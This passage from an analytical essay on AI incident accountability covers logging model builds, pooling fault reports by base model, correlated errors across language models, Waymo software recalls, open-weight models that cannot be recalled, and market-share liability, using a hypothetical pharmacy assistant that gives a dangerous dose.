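| Dated model version, not an alias | The GPT-4o update | The developer |
| Model that answered, if not the one requested | Claude Fable 5 | The developer, or the firm that set up the switch |
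| Version of the classifiers and any hidden prompt | Fable 5's undisclosed limits | The developer |
| Group of servers, type of chip and serving software | Anthropic's 2025 faults | The developer or cloud company |
| Settings, such as how much the model reasons | Claude Code in 2026 | The firm that built the product |

These should be separate entries. A single hash of the whole configuration would be even less useful for grouping complaints than a hash of the weights, because customers' saved notes differ. With separate entries, an investigator can look for what the complaints have in common. Suppose six customers report bad doses, and all six requests went through a group of servers that handles 16% of traffic. If the servers were unrelated to the errors, the chance of all six requests going through them would be 0.16⁶, or about one in 60,000. Anthropic struggled to make this kind of connection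 in August 2025, and an investigator could make it without reading anyone's conversation.

Storing the record would take little space, since a kilobyte per reply would add only half a gigabyte a year to C's logs. Developers have better reasons to object to publishing it, because details of the classifiers could help people evade them, and details of the servers could help attackers and competitors. A could instead attach a code such as "build 7731" to each reply and keep the description of that build for investigators. As with C's daily logs, an independent body could hold a hash of the description so that investigators could detect any later edits.

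The larger cost is keeping old builds working, and it rises with every update. A developer that had to preserve every build for ten years might release fewer updates, including fewer safety fixes. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the descriptions and weights for as long as customers can sue, and a working copy of the full system for perhaps a year, or longer once someone reports serious harm.

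Even this record would miss some faults. The bug that removed the most likely word appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Whether it appeared also depended on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. To reproduce one customer's answer exactly, A might need to know which other people's questions the same chip was processing at the time.

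## Faults in a base model shared by many deployments

An investigator who can't reproduce the answer that led to one customer's overdose may still find the cause if other people have received similar answers. Those people may well be customers of other companies, since many companies build on the same base model.

### What 400 separate records would miss

Suppose A's model gives a dangerous dose once in every million conversations. The model runs in 400 deployments, and each handles 100,000 conversations a year. Each deployment therefore averages 0.1 incidents a year, and the chance that it has none in a given year is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%.

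| Incidents in the year | Number of deployments |
|---|---|
| None | 362 |
| One | 36 |
| Two or more | 2 |

Nearly every operator that sees the fault sees it only once, and could reasonably call it a freak event. An operator would have to run its assistant for 30 years to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

Records pooled by base model would show about 40 incidents in the same year. If A's previous model had caused about 20, an analyst would have good reason to investigate the new one. Within a single deployment, the expected number of incidents would rise only from 0.05 to 0.1, which nobody could notice.

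Pooling by fine-tune gives a result in between. If 20 firms like B each supply 20 of the deployments, each firm can expect two incidents, and about three of the firms will see none. But the fine-tune would be the better unit if all 40 injured customers had used one firm's product. An authority can compare the two explanations only if each report names both the base model and the fine-tune.

The figure of 40 also depends on perfect reporting. If one injured customer in ten complained, and half of the resulting reports named the base model, the pooled record would contain two incidents. The EU's draft form for high-risk systems has no field for the base model, so the actual share naming it may be lower than half.

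### One incident or forty

The AI Incident Database has had to decide how to file failures that repeat. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, distinguish three kinds of record:

- An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm.
- An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to happen, or that nobody has yet detected. One example is the finding that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software, as long as nobody has used the trick on a real car.
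- A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as an incident already in the database.

A's dosing fault would be an issue if a researcher found it before anyone was hurt. The first overdose would be an incident, and the other 39 might be variants. But an editor can file them as variants only after learning that they share a cause, which the investigation is meant to establish. It is also unclear whether two pharmacies that use different fine-tunes of A's model have "the same" system.

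*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes several database entries for crashes involving the same self-driving car models, where the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, raised a different problem, because editors could treat it as a single event or count each family separately. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is still no agreed way to count the harm when one model harms people across many deployments.

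If an incident database records 40 injuries from one fault as a single entry, they look no worse than one injury. Separate entries would show the number of injuries but make one fault look like 40, and the yearly incident count could rise simply because editors had started splitting cases.

Computer security avoids the choice by recording vulnerabilities and incidents separately. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each known vulnerability one shared identifier. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. If attackers had used it against ten companies, there would have been ten incidents but still one vulnerability.

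The same arrangement would suit the pharmacy case. Each of the 40 overdoses would have its own record, with a date, a customer and an operator, and each record would link to a shared identifier for the dosing fault. These records would be easier to correct than variants, which attach later cases to an earlier incident. If that incident turned out to have a different cause, an editor would have to refile every case attached to it.

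AI faults are harder to catalogue than software flaws. Security researchers can usually demonstrate a software vulnerability on demand, but a fault that appears once in a million conversations may be impossible to demonstrate without the conversation that triggered it. Even with that conversation, the model may answer correctly most of the time. The list of affected products is also less certain, because fine-tuning might have removed the fault or made it more common. An identifier for a suspected fault would therefore need to include how often testers had reproduced it and in which fine-tuned models.

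### How often different models make the same mistake

Pooling by base model works best if products built on the same model tend to fail in the same way. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but that the effect of sharing a base model depended on how developers had adapted it. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found some people whom every available system failed.

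Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. Two good models will agree most of the time just by being right, so for every pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

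| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions per model | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that agreed more than chance predicts | 100% | 97.5% |

In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement between models, and sharing an architecture with about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Such a result is a good reason to test whether one model descends from the other.

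Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Nobody could detect this from a single firm's records, because every firm rejects three quarters of its applicants anyway.

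Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already used shared errors to sort models into groups. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that models which failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The 87% figure suggests that C would gain less than it might hope from having a second company's model check each dose. It doesn't show that models have become more alike since 2025, because the questions, and perhaps the measure, differ from those of Kim and colleagues.

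These results make it harder to infer a common base model from matching mistakes. Suppose customers of two pharmacy chains report that the chains' AI assistants gave the same wrong dose, and an investigator starts with a 50% estimate that the assistants share a base model. Two closely related Llama models in the Helm data gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Using that rate for assistants with a shared base model, the identical mistakes would raise the estimate to 74% if unrelated models matched a third of the time, as they would by chance. With the average match rate in the Helm data, 60%, the estimate rises to only 62%.

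The studies also can't show why models agree. Developers may have trained on the same outdated web page, in which case a fault could extend well beyond A's model. A question may have one especially tempting wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case accurate models would agree on the right answer and the researchers would count it as a shared error. Two models can also share an architecture, meaning the design of the network, without sharing any weights. The figures are therefore only indirect evidence about what B's fine-tune inherits from A. Records of actual failures that name the base model would be better evidence than any leaderboard.

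### Recalling a fleet

The ideal remedy for a shared fault would correct every copy at once. Vehicle recalls can come close. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its stop arm was still out.

Waymo's recall covered software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Waymo explained in its filing to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses. After the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, this feature began to make cars move off too early. Engineers found the fault by analysing a rise in such events. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, so at least 3,055 of the recalled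 vehicles had none, and separate records for each car would have shown very little about the fault.

By 17 November every affected vehicle had the correction, about two weeks before Waymo formally decided on a recall. Waymo could move this fast because it owned all the vehicles, knew which software each was running, and had no other owners to notify.

A fleet-wide response can begin before there is a permanent fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded road on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that all 3,791 affected vehicles had new maps and tighter limits on driving in bad weather by the end of that day. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix in May.

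But an update that reaches every vehicle may still not fix the fault. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether Waymo's school-bus update had solved the problem. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

Something similar happened with roadworks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 occasions in April and May when its cars entered freeway construction zones. All 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless operation on freeways had new software by 29 June. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo announced another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, days after California had barred its cars from freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On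 The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. A fault identifier should therefore stay open after a fix, so that new cases can show whether the fix worked.

If A's model runs only on A's own servers, A, like Waymo, can correct all 400 deployments with one update, but this would change 400 products before their makers had tested them. A could reasonably impose the update first and give B time to test afterwards if the fault puts people in hospital, but letting B test first would be safer if the fault is rare and minor.

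### Weights that nobody can recall

A recall of this kind is impossible if other firms have downloaded the weights. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A can release a corrected version, but B's copy of the old one will keep working, and A may not know that B has it.

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) examined this problem among American firms that build on Chinese open-weight models, in a report published on 20 November. They compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove. A model is harder to find than a radio on a tower because, they write, it can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products"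 without any sign of its origin.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the committees learned about three companies:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day.
- DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though the company could move most other uses almost immediately.
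- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Bot Mutiny adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. If Alibaba found a dangerous fault in Qwen, it would have no customer list to consult.

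The report argues for restricting Chinese models, and the committees call the three companies illustrative. The report's point about tracing applies to models from any country, because an American or French developer that publishes its weights loses track of them just as completely.

Some operators, such as Airbnb, are large enough to detect rare faults without pooling. Airbnb's assistant handles about 29 million interactions a year, so a fault that occurred once per million interactions would produce about 29 incidents a year. A small pharmacy using the same model might see none in decades. If Airbnb published the fault and named the exact base model, the pharmacy could check whether it was affected.

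That check is the idea behind an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other parts inside a product. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend one, along with a standard for recording where models come from. With such a list, A would publish the fault's identifier and B would look it up, so A would not need to find B. This works only for firms that keep accurate lists and read the notices, but it would reach far more firms than A could alone.

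Even a firm that receives the notice may need months to act on it. B's fine-tune changed the old weights, and B can't assume the same changes will work on the corrected ones, so it may have to repeat its training and all its tests. In the meantime it can restrict the product, as Waymo did for floods, for example by blocking any dose above the recommended maximum.

### When nobody can identify the model

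Suppose B and C have both gone bankrupt and their records are lost. The customer can show that a defective base model caused the overdose, but not whose model it was. The Supreme Court of California faced a comparable problem with a drug in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980).

Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters of women who took it developed cancer, at least 10 or 12 years after exposure. Judith Sindell, who had a malignant tumour, could not find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills her mother took. The court considered three existing theories and rejected them all:

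- Under alternative liability, when two hunters carelessly fire towards someone and one of them hits him, each is liable unless he can prove that the other did it. But both hunters were in court. Only five DES makers were before this one, and the real culprit might not have been among them.
- Under concert of action, people who carry out a wrongful plan together are all liable. Relying on each other's drug tests did not amount to such a plan.
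- Industry-wide liability came from a case about six makers of blasting caps who followed the same safety practices. The court thought it unsuitable for 200 companies whose standards largely came from the government.

The court then voted four to three to create a new rule, market-share liability, and let the case proceed. The rule applies when the defendants made a product from an identical formula and the claimant, through no fault of her own, can't identify the maker. She must sue companies that together account for a substantial share of the market. Each company then pays damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the product that hurt her. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

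The reasoning is that errors in single cases cancel out over many. A company with 30% of sales will pay 30% of the damages, mostly to people it didn't injure, but its total payments should roughly equal the harm its own pills did. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the claimant's injury, and that the majority had not defined "substantial". In a DES case five years later, the Supreme Court of California held that a company's 10% share of the national market was not enough.

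The rule fits AI badly, mainly because base models aren't made to an identical formula. Suppose two developers each supply half of all pharmacy assistants. One developer's model gives a dangerous dose once per million conversations, and the other's does so three times. The safer developer causes a quarter of the overdoses but would pay half of the damages. The overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues found weakens this objection slightly, but models that share 60% of their wrong answers are still far from identical.

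The formula is identical when many companies host the same downloaded weights, but here the customer knows who designed the faulty model but not which company ran it. Dividing the damages among the hosts would make firms pay for a fault they had no part in creating.

Market shares would also be hard to measure. The court used sales of DES for preventing miscarriages, and the equivalent would be each model's share of conversations about medicines, which no public source counts. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading repository, but one download may serve 80,000 people a day while another is never used. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the adoption of open models inherently hard to measure. A claimant might also struggle to bring foreign developers before an American court, and without them the remaining defendants might not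 make up a substantial share of the market.

A presumption against the firm that kept no record of the model, like the one in the EU's product liability rules, is usually a better solution than market-share liability. The *Sindell* court blamed the missing evidence mainly on the passage of time and did not find the drug companies at fault for it. When nobody can tell which model an assistant used, however, the most likely reason is that a firm chose not to record it. The presumption puts the cost on that firm, which could have prevented the problem. The two-hunters rule could also work if B's surviving records narrowed the choice to two models and both developers were in court and had been careless. Market-share liability is a last resort for cases in which even that much is unknown and no solvent manufacturer or operator remains.

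### Operators that skipped testing

Operators have an interest in blaming the base model. C could point to 40 similar overdoses, say that A's model caused them all, and argue that nothing C did would have mattered. If courts and regulators accepted this argument too readily, operators would have less reason to test what they buy.

Whether testing would have mattered depends on how common the fault is. If it occurs once per million conversations, testing the assistant on 1,000 typical questions before launch would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding it, so C's failure to test made almost no difference. If it occurs once in 200, the chance would have been over 99%, and the failure to test counts heavily against C. C can't tell from its own records which rate is right, because one overdose is compatible with both if few customers ask about that medicine. Records pooled across deployments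 give a much better estimate.

Operators can also take precautions other than testing. Suppose 100 of the 400 deployments block doses above the recommended maximum, and all 40 injured customers used the other 300. If the block made no difference and the deployments were otherwise alike, the chance of this would be 0.75⁴⁰, or about one in 100,000. This would be strong evidence that the other 300 operators could have prevented the injuries, whatever was wrong with A's model. An investigator could make this comparison only because the records named the base model as well as the operators.
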